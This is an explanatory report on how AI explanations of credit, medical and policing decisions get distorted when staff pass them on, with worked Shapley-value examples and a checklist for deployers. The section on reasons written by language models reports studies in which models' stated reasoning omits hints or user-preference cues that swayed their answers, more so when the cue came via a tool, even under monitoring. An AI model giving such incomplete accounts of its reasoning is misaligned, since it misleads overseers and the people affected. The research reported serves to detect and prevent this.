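# Keeping AI explanations faithful when managers, clinicians and officials pass them on to the people affected

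## How an AI explanation reaches the person it concerns

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to score people or recommend what to do about them. The applicant, employee or patient usually learns what happened and why from a staff member who has read the system's output, not from the system itself. The explanation often also passes through a software tool and a form letter, and it can change at every stage.

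The source explanation is the reasons that an AI system, or a tool applied to it, gives for an output, before any person passes them on. The relayer is the person, such as a loan officer, manager, clinician or official, who receives those reasons and explains the output to someone else. The affected person is the one the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system, and the provider is the one that built it.

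### From the model to the phone call

Dana, an invented applicant, asks a bank for a $15,000 loan. The bank's model estimates from her credit record that she has a 30% chance of defaulting. Nothing in the record shows that she was ill and off work when she ran up her card balances. The model's developers wanted a number that separates borrowers who repay from those who do not.

The 30% figure contains no reasons, so the bank runs an explanation tool on the model. One common kind of tool produces a feature attribution, which is a number for each input showing how much it contributed to this output. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) describes how such a tool can pick a leading reason. The tool starts with reference applicants who passed, replaces their details with the refused applicant's, one group of details at a time, and records how the score changes.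 Each change depends on the order in which the groups are replaced, so the tool averages each group's changes over every order to get that group's Shapley value.

Suppose a reference applicant scored 10%, Dana scored 30%, and the two differ only in their card balances and recent applications for credit. Switching to Dana's card balances first raises the reference applicant's score to 22%, and then switching to her recent applications raises it to 30%. In the other order, the applications raise it to 14% and the balances then raise it to 30%. Card balances therefore account for 14 points of the 20-point gap, the average of 12 and 16, and recent applications account for 6, the average of 8 and 4. This makes card balances the leading reason, though the split could differ with another reference applicant.

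The loan officer may see far less than this. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in the United States, five of them in finance, where automated systems approved or denied loans and staff told the customers. One loan officer's system returned only "no" or "refer with caution". When two friends in very similar situations got opposite answers, he could only say, "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry." A banker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." *From Tool to Agent* calls someone in this position the explainer-of-record. Such a person wants to get through an awkward conversation and give the customer something useful, and will offer whatever reasons are available.

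After the call, the lender sends Dana a letter. US lenders that refuse credit must send an adverse action notice stating the specific, principal reasons for the refusal. Lenders often give these as reason codes, which are standard short phrases such as "too many recent inquiries". The staff who draft the letter want wording that a regulator would accept. Dana wants the loan or, failing that, to know what went wrong, but she has only the letter and her memory of the call.

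### Plausible at every link

An explanation passed on to the person it concerns can be plausible without being faithful. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what actually produced the output or decision, and plausibility is how convincing it sounds to the person hearing it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew this distinction for language software and gave the example of a program that learns to write explanations by imitating ones that people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing ties them to the model being explained. They argued that where an explanation carries legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, still define faithfulness as a relation between an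 explanation and a model's behaviour on a particular input, although the ways of measuring it disagree with one another. Language models have the same weakness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive yet miss the computations that influenced the output.

The tool gives Dana's card balances a value of 14 and her recent applications a value of 6. The officer's screen shows only the bank's category for the top reason, "level of debt", which is accurate. The officer has handled many refusals for debt, mostly for people who earned too little to carry it, so he tells Dana that her income is too low for another loan. His explanation is consistent with the screen, but income was never among the model's inputs. Dana takes on extra shifts, waits a few months and applies again with the same card balances,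 and the bank refuses her again.

Nobody in this story lied or said anything a colleague would have questioned. The officer checked his sentence against the screen and past cases, and Dana checked it against what she knew of her own finances. Neither could check it against the model, so a reasonable-sounding error would pass their checks as easily as the truth.

People who relay explanations do fill gaps this way. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for a South Korean ride-pooling service whose software sets the routes. The drivers had little training in the system's logic or access to it, but passengers wanted to know why the car had changed course. One driver would tell them that another passenger had joined, and a second driver would say it was "the most efficient route overall". A missing or weak answer could lead the passenger to distrust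 the driver. The researchers warn that explanations made up this way may not match the system's logic, and they expect the same of staff who have to explain automated loan rejections. The interviews, all from one service, show that drivers construct reasons but not how often those reasons are wrong. The extension to lending is their conjecture, though the bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed were clearly in a similar position.

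### The output and the decision

Even a perfect account of the model can mislead Dana, because she wants to know why the bank refused her, and the refusal did not depend on the model alone. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes a model's output from the decision in its guidance. The ICO's *Definitions* describes an output as a prediction, recommendation or classification, and the decision as the action that follows, which a person may take after considering other information too.

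Suppose the bank refuses anyone above 25% unless an officer makes an exception. The attribution explains why Dana scored 30%, but not why the cutoff is 25%. The bank's managers chose that cutoff and could change it next quarter. The decision also depends on the officer, whose role can vary considerably.

The officer may override the model. If it had returned 15% and he had refused the applicant anyway because her payslips looked odd, the tool would accurately explain why her risk was low but not why she was refused. Perhaps more often, an officer weighs the score against other things. He may then fall into selective adherence, following an algorithm's advice when it fits what he already believes and setting it aside when it does not. In that case, the model's reasons explain only part of the decision, and his own beliefs explain the rest. Or he may rubber-stamp the result, clicking "agree"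 within seconds. The score and the cut-off then do account for the outcome, but a letter that adds "a member of our lending team has reviewed your application" is misleading, because nobody made a judgement about the application.

*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) points out that explanations of a model do not cover what the people who apply it go on to decide. In practice, this means that where a person was meaningfully involved, the organisation must also explain how and why that person reached the judgement, according to *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook from the ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body.

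An organisation may not know whether its staff or its AI tool made a decision. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* drew on evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded that many were likely relying on solely automated decisions, without meaningful human involvement. Most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers generally. It does show that a company can misstate in good faith who made a decision. Workplace habit helps explain how this happens. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the system had made its recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending."

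A decision can even be made outside the organisation that announces it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score from a third party is itself the decision when the lender relies on it decisively.

Dana therefore needs end-to-end faithfulness, which means what she was told accurately describes what produced the decision, including any part people played in it.

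### Three distortions

People who pass on AI explanations distort them in three main ways. The first is simplification. A loan officer who tells an applicant "You've got too much debt" leaves out the recent applications, the cut-off and the fact that only card balances counted. Some shortening is unavoidable on the telephone, and the harm depends on what the officer omits.

In motivated reframing, the person passing on an explanation changes the reasons to suit themselves. An officer whose hunch about the payslips decided the outcome might say, "It came down purely to the numbers." Jacovi and Goldberg touched on this motive in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), arguing that plausibility is better seen as an incentive of the explainer than as a property of the explanation. People explain to teach and to check their understanding, but also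 to assign blame, justify themselves and persuade.

People passing on a decision may also shift blame by presenting it as the machine's, so that they or their organisation answer for less of it. A banker might say, "The computer turned you down, there was nothing I could do." Sohn and colleagues cite earlier research on shop cashiers who blamed self-checkout machines to smooth over conflicts with customers. However, the banker's statement can be true. The bankers Lee and colleagues interviewed had little or no power to change a refusal, even when they thought the system had missed something important, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster. Whether "the computer decided" is a distortion depends on who could have decided otherwise, and even where the banker could not, the bank chose the system and the cut-off for approval. Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025), in *Accountability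 Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, argue for joint accountability among everyone involved in a medical decision, partly to avoid this kind of scapegoating.

### What the affected person needs it for

For *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), Woodruff, Anderson and colleagues held five workshops in late 2019 with 60 members of the public in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants discussed hypothetical AI decisions on credit, job applications, stroke diagnosis and policing. They wanted explanations mainly so they could act on them. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," said one American. Another added that a good explanation might show there were no grounds for appeal. Participants also hoped to catch wrong data and learn how to improve, and some saw an explanation as a sign of respect. Several saw no need for reasons when a camera had caught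 a driver running a red light, or when a system was accurate enough and they could still appeal. The sample was too small to represent four countries, but the participants themselves made the link between explanation and appeal.

These uses call for different information. Dana needs the main reasons, in words she knows, to understand the refusal. She needs the data itself to correct an error. The bank's file still shows a balance on a card she cleared in March, which she could discover from the recorded balance and its date but not from the phrase "high card balances."

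People need still more information to contest a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. Some of that information barely counts as an explanation. If the model was very uncertain about Dana, knowing this would help her argue that the bank should look again, even though it wouldn't tell her why she scored 30%. She also needs to know who made the decision and where to complain. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) lists failures that investigators have documented where states used algorithms to make decisions: people weren't told that a decision had been made, or they got an inadequate explanation or too little information on how to appeal.

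To do better next time, a person needs a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. The banker in Lee and colleagues' interviews phrased this need as "Which levers do I need to pull?" When finance workers designed their own explanations in a companion study, *The AI-DEC* (2024), they included practical steps towards a different outcome. An attribution is a poor substitute. Dana could get under the bank's 25% line by waiting until her recent applications no longer count, which would bring her score to 22% with her card balances unchanged. Given only an attribution, she would naturally start with the balances, because they carry more than twice the weight of the applications. In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed prototype explanations to 32 laypeople, some of whom similarly assumed that the factors with the largest numbers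 were causes and planned to act on them first. One would have changed her diet and skipped the gym because body weight outranked exercise.

A false reason does the most damage here. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the term soundness for a guarantee that the stated reason is the real one. In its example, a bank says it refused a loan for lack of collateral. If the applicant then produces collateral, she can fairly expect the bank to reverse its decision. Dana's extra shifts tested the reason she was given and showed that it was false.

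One sentence over the phone cannot serve all these purposes, so the idea is to give the person passing on the explanation a handover record, a structured output containing the reasons, the data used, the limits, and who decided what.

### How much research covers the whole chain

Very little research on explainable AI follows an explanation past the model's immediate user to the person it concerns, and much of the research doesn't study the user either. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.70% of the total, tested their explanations on human subjects. In healthcare, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covered 82 user studies. It accepted studies with patients as well as healthcare professionals, but excluded any in which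 people had generated the explanations, so it did not cover a doctor's retelling.

A few studies have examined the second link, but only from the relayer's side. Jin and colleagues asked participants how they would pass an AI's diabetes prediction on to relatives or a doctor. Some would have presented it as their own opinion without mentioning the AI, and many wanted a written report to refer to. Sohn and colleagues spoke to relayers about their work, as did Lee and colleagues. None of these researchers recorded the conversation with the affected person or compared what that person heard with what the system had computed, so nobody yet knows how often cases like Dana's occur.

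## Checking the AI's explanation before anyone passes it on

If the bank's explanation tool gives the wrong reason, the loan officer cannot correct it afterwards. Only someone with access to the model can change an input, run the model again and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies. That person usually works for the deployer. The check is difficult because researchers have several ways of testing an explanation, and the results can conflict.

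### How a Shapley value divides up a score

Dana differed from the reference applicant in only two ways. Real models use more inputs, and some inputs matter only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues give a small example of such a combination.

The model in their example scores applicants in log-odds of default. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so Dana's 30% chance of default means odds of about 0.43. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, and credit models often use them because separate risks add up on this scale. A refused applicant differs from an approved reference applicant in four ways. Her late payments add 3 to the log-odds and her many credit inquiries add 2.5. She also has a short credit history and high utilization, meaning she uses a large share of her card limits. Together these two add 4, but either one alone adds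 nothing. Her log-odds are therefore 9.5 higher than the reference applicant's.

The tool averages over orders as it did for Dana, but four factors have 24 possible orders rather than two. Late payments add 3 in every order and inquiries add 2.5, so those are their averages. Between credit history and utilization, whichever is switched first adds nothing and the other adds the whole 4. Each is switched after the other in 12 of the 24 orders, so each averages 2.

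The four values add up to 9.5. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* points out that Shapley values always add up to the gap, so a correct total is no evidence that the lender chose a sensible reference applicant. The paper also treats card balance, card limit and utilization as one group, because utilization is the balance divided by the limit, and changing one alone would create a record that no applicant could have. But a large value for the group doesn't show which of the three a refusal letter should name.

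Suppose the letter has room for two reasons. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed naming the factors with the largest Shapley values, which here are late payments and inquiries. But lowering the applicant's utilization to the reference level, with nothing else changed, would reduce her log-odds by 4, while clearing the late payments would reduce them by only 3 and clearing the inquiries by 2.5. (A longer credit history would also reduce them by 4, but she can't get one right away.) Because the letter would leave out utilization, it would give her no reason to check whether the credit bureau had misreported it.

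### Three tests of the same letter

Whether that letter is faithful depends on the test used. Three common tests change the applicant's record and compare the model's new score with the old one.

Comprehensiveness measures how much the score depended on the named factors. The tester removes them, here by setting them to the reference applicant's values, and sees how far the score falls. A larger fall is better. Removing late payments and inquiries lowers the score by 5.5. A letter that named late payments and utilization instead would do better, because removing those two lowers the score by 7.

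Sufficiency measures how much of the score the named factors produce on their own. The tester keeps those factors, sets everything else to the reference values, and measures how far the score falls below the original. A smaller shortfall is better. Late payments and inquiries produce 5.5 of the 9.5, a shortfall of 4. Late payments and utilization produce only 3, because high utilization adds nothing without the short history. The rival letter therefore does worse, with a shortfall of 6.5.

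Infidelity measures how accurate the numbers behind the reasons are. The tester changes an input, uses the attribution to predict how far the score will move, and squares the difference between the predicted and actual movement. Infidelity is the average of those squares over many changes, and lower is better. If the changes are the four single corrections, the fall predicted from the Shapley values for utilization is 2, but the real fall is 4. The error is the same for credit history and zero for the other two, so the infidelity is the average of 4, 4, 0 and 0, which is 2. An attribution that gave the full 4 to each of the two interacting factors, credit history and utilization, would have an infidelity of zero. Those two factors would then be its leading reasons, but a letter naming them does worst on comprehensiveness.

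| Reasons in the letter | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, utilization | 6.5 | 7 |
| Credit history, utilization | 5.5 | 4 |

Shanklin and colleagues use a constructed model with four yes-or-no inputs and three candidate explanations to prove that different tests can rank the same explanations differently. A different explanation scores best on each of the three tests, which measure infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The explanation with zero infidelity scores worst on the other two tests. Its sufficiency is 19, compared with 13 and 14 for the other explanations (lower is better), and its comprehensiveness is 14, compared with 15 and 19 (higher is better).

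They think the problem is that calling an explanation faithful doesn't specify what it claims. "Late payments and inquiries" could mean that the score would have been much lower without them, or that these two were enough to produce most of it. Choosing a test means choosing one of those readings, so the choice should depend on what people will do with the explanation. Dana's letter will contain no numbers, so low infidelity is of little use to her unless the explanation also ranks the right reasons highest.

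They give arguments for and against using Shapley values when factors interact, but don't settle on a rule. Shapley values divide a joint effect among the factors, which avoids counting it twice. But a refusal notice should also direct people to the changes and errors that matter most, and Shapley values can hide one of these. Ranking factors by what correcting each one would achieve can also miss reasons. If a model applies a penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so neither would appear as a reason. They also considered only refusals that a model and its cut-off produce without human intervention, so even a settled test would not cover the officer's part in a decision.

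### Which applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues say the reference applicant should be someone close to the approval line. A refused applicant wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her, and the closest comparison is with someone who was only just approved. The official commentary on Regulation B, the US rule on refusal notices, lists comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one acceptable method. A notice that is meant to teach should show where the application fell short of qualifying, rather than where it fell short of an excellent application.

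The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but the bank's researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile, set at the 75th percentile of every input. If an applicant is compared with someone who has a twenty-year credit file, a short credit history may explain most of the gap between them, even though the lender approves many people with short histories. The resulting reason would describe the comparison accurately but give the applicant poor advice.

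Even when a refused applicant is compared only with borderline approvals, the choice of which ones can change the leading reason for the refusal. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* simulated credit records and compared each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. Switching from 50 picked at random to the 50 most similar to the applicant changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, which was known because the records were simulated, changed it for only about 7%. In this simulation, the lender's choice of comparison mattered much more than the accuracy of its model.

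One applicant in the simulation had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her card limit. The randomly chosen reference applicants also averaged 53%, so her card use explained nothing and delinquency was the leading reason by a wide margin. The similar reference applicants had all missed payments too, but they averaged 27%, so card use became the leading reason when she was compared with them. The authors selected this case because it was extreme. Neither answer is an error, so a lender has some room to pick the comparison it prefers.

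The same paper distinguishes evidence about a borrower from a reason for refusing her. Suppose 10% of applicants with otherwise similar records default, and learning about one applicant's card use raises that estimate to 20%. Her odds of default have risen from 0.11 to 0.25, so her card use is strong evidence of risk. But this doesn't show that card use made the difference between her score and a passing one. A loan officer could easily infer the second claim from the first, so the tool's output should state which one it supports.

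Retraining a model can also change the reasons given for its decisions. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, varying only the random seed used in training. The models predicted default almost equally well. When inputs were ranked by Shapley values, the credit limit came first in 96 models, but the latest bill came third in only 56, and one input in the middle of the ranking took 25 different positions, from 15th to 61st. These rankings cover the whole dataset, so they don't show how often an individual's reasons would change, but they are a reason for caution about including a third or fourth reason in a letter, and about explaining a past refusal with a model retrained since.

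### When two methods contradict each other

A tool may also come with two explanation methods that give different answers about the same output. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units software predictions that a patient would deteriorate, along with explanations from two methods. Each method listed the three factors that had contributed most to the prediction. For one patient, the first method's main factor matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, but none of the second method's factors did.

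Most of the clinicians weren't troubled when the explanations disagreed, provided the prediction was right. "The fact they don't agree is not [an issue]," said one senior doctor, who could think of many cases where different evidence led to the same conclusion. Some took the disagreement as a reason to look harder at the output. Another senior doctor preferred one method because "it fits with my ground truth."

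This attitude is reasonable for a clinician at the bedside, since the alert is meant to get someone to examine the patient, but it is a poor way to choose what to tell the family. A doctor who keeps the explanation that fits his own view has chosen it because it is plausible, and the relatives will take it as the computer's reason. The study also gave clinicians only correct predictions, so we can't tell from it whether a contradiction would have helped them catch a wrong one.

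### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can explain their answers in prose that a manager, clinician or official could read out unchanged. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes two ways such an explanation can fail. It is incomplete if it omits a factor that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites one that did not. The paper gives the example of asking whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman is better qualified to be a nurse. If the candidates' sex influenced the answer but the explanation mentioned only their skills, the explanation would be incomplete, even if it sounded sensible.

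*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes the basic test, which needs no access to the model's internals. The tester changes one factor in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changes and whether the new explanation mentions that factor. The explanation should mention the factor if the decision changed, and not otherwise.

Most experiments of this kind plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. The hints included a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was B and a data tag containing the supposed answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times, a second model judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7%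 for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and averaged 69.7%. Among the hint types, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for claims that the model had given the same answer in an earlier conversation.

These percentages depend heavily on how they are measured. Young's average was 82.6% under an alternative scoring method. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged such hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was higher, at 74.8%, probably partly because the new hints were more explicit. A deployer therefore can't apply a rate from a published study to its own system.

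For people who pass explanations on, Young's most useful finding is that reasoning models acknowledge a hint far more often in their working than in their answer. These models write out their working before they answer, and users often see only the answer. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their working in about 87.5% of cases and in their answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A loan officer or clinician who receives only the answer would miss the hint's influence even where the model had recorded it in its working.

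Closed commercial models have done no better. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. When told that a wrong option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. All three models now have successors, whose rates may differ.

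The same researchers blanked out, one at a time, the parts of each question that the model's stated reasoning relied on. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which they take as a sign that the stated steps often didn't determine it. This evidence is weaker than the hint results because a medical case usually contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so removing one may change nothing even if the model used them all. Single corrections in a credit model have the same limitation.

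*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest models in a test of this type. The researchers tested 15 open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6, on questions where a model might tailor its answer to the user's views, such as one about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They revealed the user's leanings in a plain summary or left the model to infer them from raw material such as emails or browsing history. They put the summary or raw material either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool that the model had called.

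When an answer followed the user's leanings, all 15 models were less likely to record the decision to tailor it if they got the information from a tool or had to infer it than if it was in the user's message. The gap between user message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close this gap.

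Offices would normally use a language model this way. Suppose a benefits agency's AI assistant reads a claimant's file, including emails in which a caseworker doubts her story, and then recommends refusal. The reasons it gives may cite the eligibility rules but omit the emails. Hint tests that put the cue in the user's message would tend to overstate how fully such a system discloses what influenced it.

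### When a checkable reason is enough

Much of this testing may be beside the point. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps someone make a single decision only so far as it lets them check the answer. In their example, software reports that a maze has a route to the exit and draws it, and the user can trace the line in seconds. Even an entirely false account of how the software found the route would do no harm, but a faithful printout of a large model's thousands of weights would be useless for checking its answer.

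They support this with a survey of studies covering 29 decision tasks. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five tasks, and those were the only ones where explanations clearly helped people and software together outperform either alone. Most of the others, including a lending task, used feature importance of the kind that Shapley values provide. A more faithful attribution may therefore bring little benefit to a loan officer deciding whether to accept a score.

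The argument is about the person making the decision, though, and it weakens when that person passes the explanation on. Fok and Weld accept that checking requires knowledge of the task. A radiologist can check for a tumour where the software has pointed, but the patient has to trust the radiologist. In lending, nobody can check the answer when the decision is made, because a 30% chance of default is a prediction.

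Besides, Dana wants to know what produced the score, not whether to believe it. A reason she can't check is useful to her only if it is true of the model. Even some of the checking that Fok and Weld value depends on faithfulness. They describe software that highlights a mark outside the lung as the reason for a lung cancer diagnosis, which should make a doctor suspicious. If the highlight didn't reflect what the software had used, the doctor would be suspicious of the wrong thing.

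Their argument does support giving people the parts they can check, such as the recorded balance that would let Dana spot the card she had paid off.

### What to verify before release

A deployer can do some of this work once for each version of a model, before anyone relies on its explanations:

1. Choose reference applicants from just above the approval line, decide how to group the inputs, and write both choices down.
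2. Rerun a sample of past refusals with another reasonable reference group and with retrained copies of the model. If the order of the reasons often changes, give relayers the reasons without a ranking.
3. If a language model writes the reasons, plant cues in test files where staff notes and emails would normally sit. Check the text that relayers will see, and not only the model's working. A model that often omits the cues should do no more than put into words the reasons that other tests have confirmed.

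The remaining checks belong to each case, and software can run most of them:

1. Confirm that the explanation comes from the same model version and the same record as the score.
2. Set every factor to its reference value in turn, including the ones the explanation leaves out, and run the model again. Repeat this for pairs. Add any factor whose correction would lower the score more than that of a factor already on the list.
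3. Attach the recorded value and its date to each reason.
4. If the explanation fails, hold it back and send the case to someone who can query the model. A relayer who receives a blank screen will probably fill it.

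## Shortening an explanation without changing what it says

An explanation that has passed these checks is usually still too long to give in full. A loan officer has a few minutes on the telephone and a letter has room for a few reasons, so someone has to shorten it. A researcher spent years observing intelligence officers in the Dutch police do this with the output of a crime-prediction system.

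### The officers who explained the crime map

Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, reports a study she did with Huysman and Sergeeva between October 2016 and April 2019, using 565 hours of observation and 33 interviews. The police had built the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) to estimate where and when burglaries, car thefts and similar crimes were likely. It divided the country into small squares, scored each one from 47 variables, such as average house price and time since the last burglary, and coloured the riskier squares on a map. Local police managers decided where to send patrols, but they hardly looked at the map and left reading it to intelligence officers, back-office staff who until then had mostly looked things up in police databases.

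The map showed these officers that a square had turned red, but not why. At first they acted as what the researchers call messengers, clicking through 168 combinations of time and crime type each week and typing every prediction into a Word document. The managers found the lists too long and too vague to use. The data scientists agreed that the bare predictions needed explaining. The lead developer suggested that, in an area with a drug problem, an officer might add that "maybe it could be junkies".

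The officers asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why the system made each prediction. "Even if it's only a top three, that's already something," one officer said. The data scientists replied that the algorithm did not easily display this. They sent a list of all the variables, which didn't show which ones had mattered for a given square. Yet CAS used logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, so software could probably have listed the inputs that contributed most to each score.

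Without that list, the officers interpreted the predictions themselves and supplied their own reasons. The managers wanted as little text as possible, so the officers cut the predictions from an average of 28 timeframes to five, and from 56 locations to two. They deleted any that made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before, though these may have been the ones that would have told managers something new. They added details to the rest, such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for former convicts, which they got from police files and from talking to colleagues on patrol. They also added possible suspects, because a manager had told them the predictions would make more sense that way. The developers had kept data about individuals out of CAS to prevent profiling, so CAS could not have marked a square red because of a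 suspect.

One officer explained that the police could patrol an area if a prediction rested on past crimes, but would do better to warn people to improve their locks if it rested on the residents' wealth. Guessing the reason for a prediction could therefore lead to the wrong response.

In the last stage the officers became curators, choosing what the managers would see. They had their IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted past police reports but made no predictions, and based their advice on it. One officer said, "We don't refer to CAS anymore." The advice shrank to a single slide that named no source. The managers usually followed it and never noticed that it no longer used predictions. The head of the intelligence department wanted to "keep these choices away from police management", who he thought just needed a clear recommendation. The journal version of the study, *In the Land of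 the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, takes its title from this stage.

The officers may have been right to distrust the system. They concluded that it predicted too many morning burglaries because victims who had been out from 8:00 to 18:00 reported the whole period, and the system counted only the start of it. The study did not test whether the officers' advice was better or worse than the predictions it replaced. Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47% in a year while the officers were still interpreting CAS. The managers gave the algorithm most of the credit, although Waardenburg notes that the fall could have had unrelated causes. By then the managers could not tell the system's reasons from the officers'.

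These listeners were managers, who valued brevity and could have asked for more. The study did not follow the people the police watched or stopped, so it can't show what anyone told them or how a wrong reason affected them. Most of the close observation took place in one department. The system also predates today's language models. A modern system might give the officers a paragraph of fluent reasons, which would leave them less to fill in but might be no easier to check.

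### What a single retelling loses

Unlike the intelligence officers, who could work from a document, a loan officer on the telephone may be working from memory, and experiments show how quickly detail then disappears. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) analysed up to ten people in each of 15 chains. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about triclosan, a disputed antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers identified 61 pieces of information in the conversations and tracked each one.

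In one chain, presented as typical, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information and the second passed on 13. Three of the original pieces reached the end, all distorted, along with two of the seven that people had added on the way. Across the 15 chains, information was most likely to disappear in the first couple of handovers. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of being lost at each handover. An explanation of a loan refusal seldom passes through more than two or three people, but it may still suffer the heaviest losses because they occur in the first handovers.

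The chains also became less alike as they went on. On average, 53% of what the first speaker in one chain said was missing from the first speaker's account in another. For the tenth speakers, the figure was 87%. Similarly, two applicants refused for the same reasons could hear different reasons from different officers.

People passed on opinions more reliably than facts. Speakers who considered triclosan dangerous tended to keep or add alarming statements and drop reassuring ones, though the correlation was weak (0.25). Listeners' views moved towards the tone of what they had heard, with a stronger correlation of 0.55. Similarly, an officer who thinks an applicant is a bad risk may pass on that impression more reliably than the reasons.

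These participants knew almost nothing about triclosan beforehand, had no notes and had no duty to be accurate, so a trained officer with the reasons on a screen should pass them on more accurately.

### Four changes

Shortening can change an explanation in four ways, and the Dutch officers made all four changes. They left out most of the predictions, turned shades of probability into flat advice, offered features of a neighbourhood as causes, and added suspects. Dana's refusal could change in the same ways:

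| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | "Your card balances and recent credit applications put you over our limit. Either alone would not have." | "Your card balances were too high." |
| Lost uncertainty | "We estimate a 30% chance that you would default." | "You wouldn't be able to repay this loan." |
| Correlation retold as cause | "People with balances like yours have defaulted more often." | "Balances like yours make people default." |
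| Invented detail | "Your level of debt was the main reason." | "Your income is too low for another loan." |

Language models increasingly do this kind of rewriting, and recent studies have measured several of these changes.

Any short version leaves something out, which matters only if the person needed it. Dana's shortened reason leaves out that she could qualify just by waiting.

How much a language model omits depends on the task. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) gave three models 1,200 hospital documents containing 9,184 labelled findings and asked for either a summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. The summaries left out 45% to 50% of the findings, and the patient versions left out 52% to 67%. Some of the omitted findings may not have mattered to the patient, but the models received no guidance about which findings did.

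Giving the model a fixed list of factors to explain works much better. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) had five models explain 400 adverse decisions about credit, employment and education, some of them hypothetical. Each model was given the three factors with the largest Shapley values and had to explain them. The explanations included between 94% and nearly 100% of the listed factors.

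Standard disclaimers can still take the place of reasons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained law school rejections in up to 250 words, it sometimes added that race and gender played no part. Explanations with this disclaimer covered 11% of the factors outside the top three, compared with 24% without it. The model added it for 38% of non-white applicants and 12% of white ones, so non-white applicants, whom it was presumably meant to reassure, tended to be told less about why they were rejected.

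**Lost uncertainty.** If the bank's estimate is accurate, seven in ten people with Dana's score would repay. Telling her "You wouldn't be able to repay" presents a three-in-ten risk as a fact about her and gives her less reason to ask the bank to reconsider.

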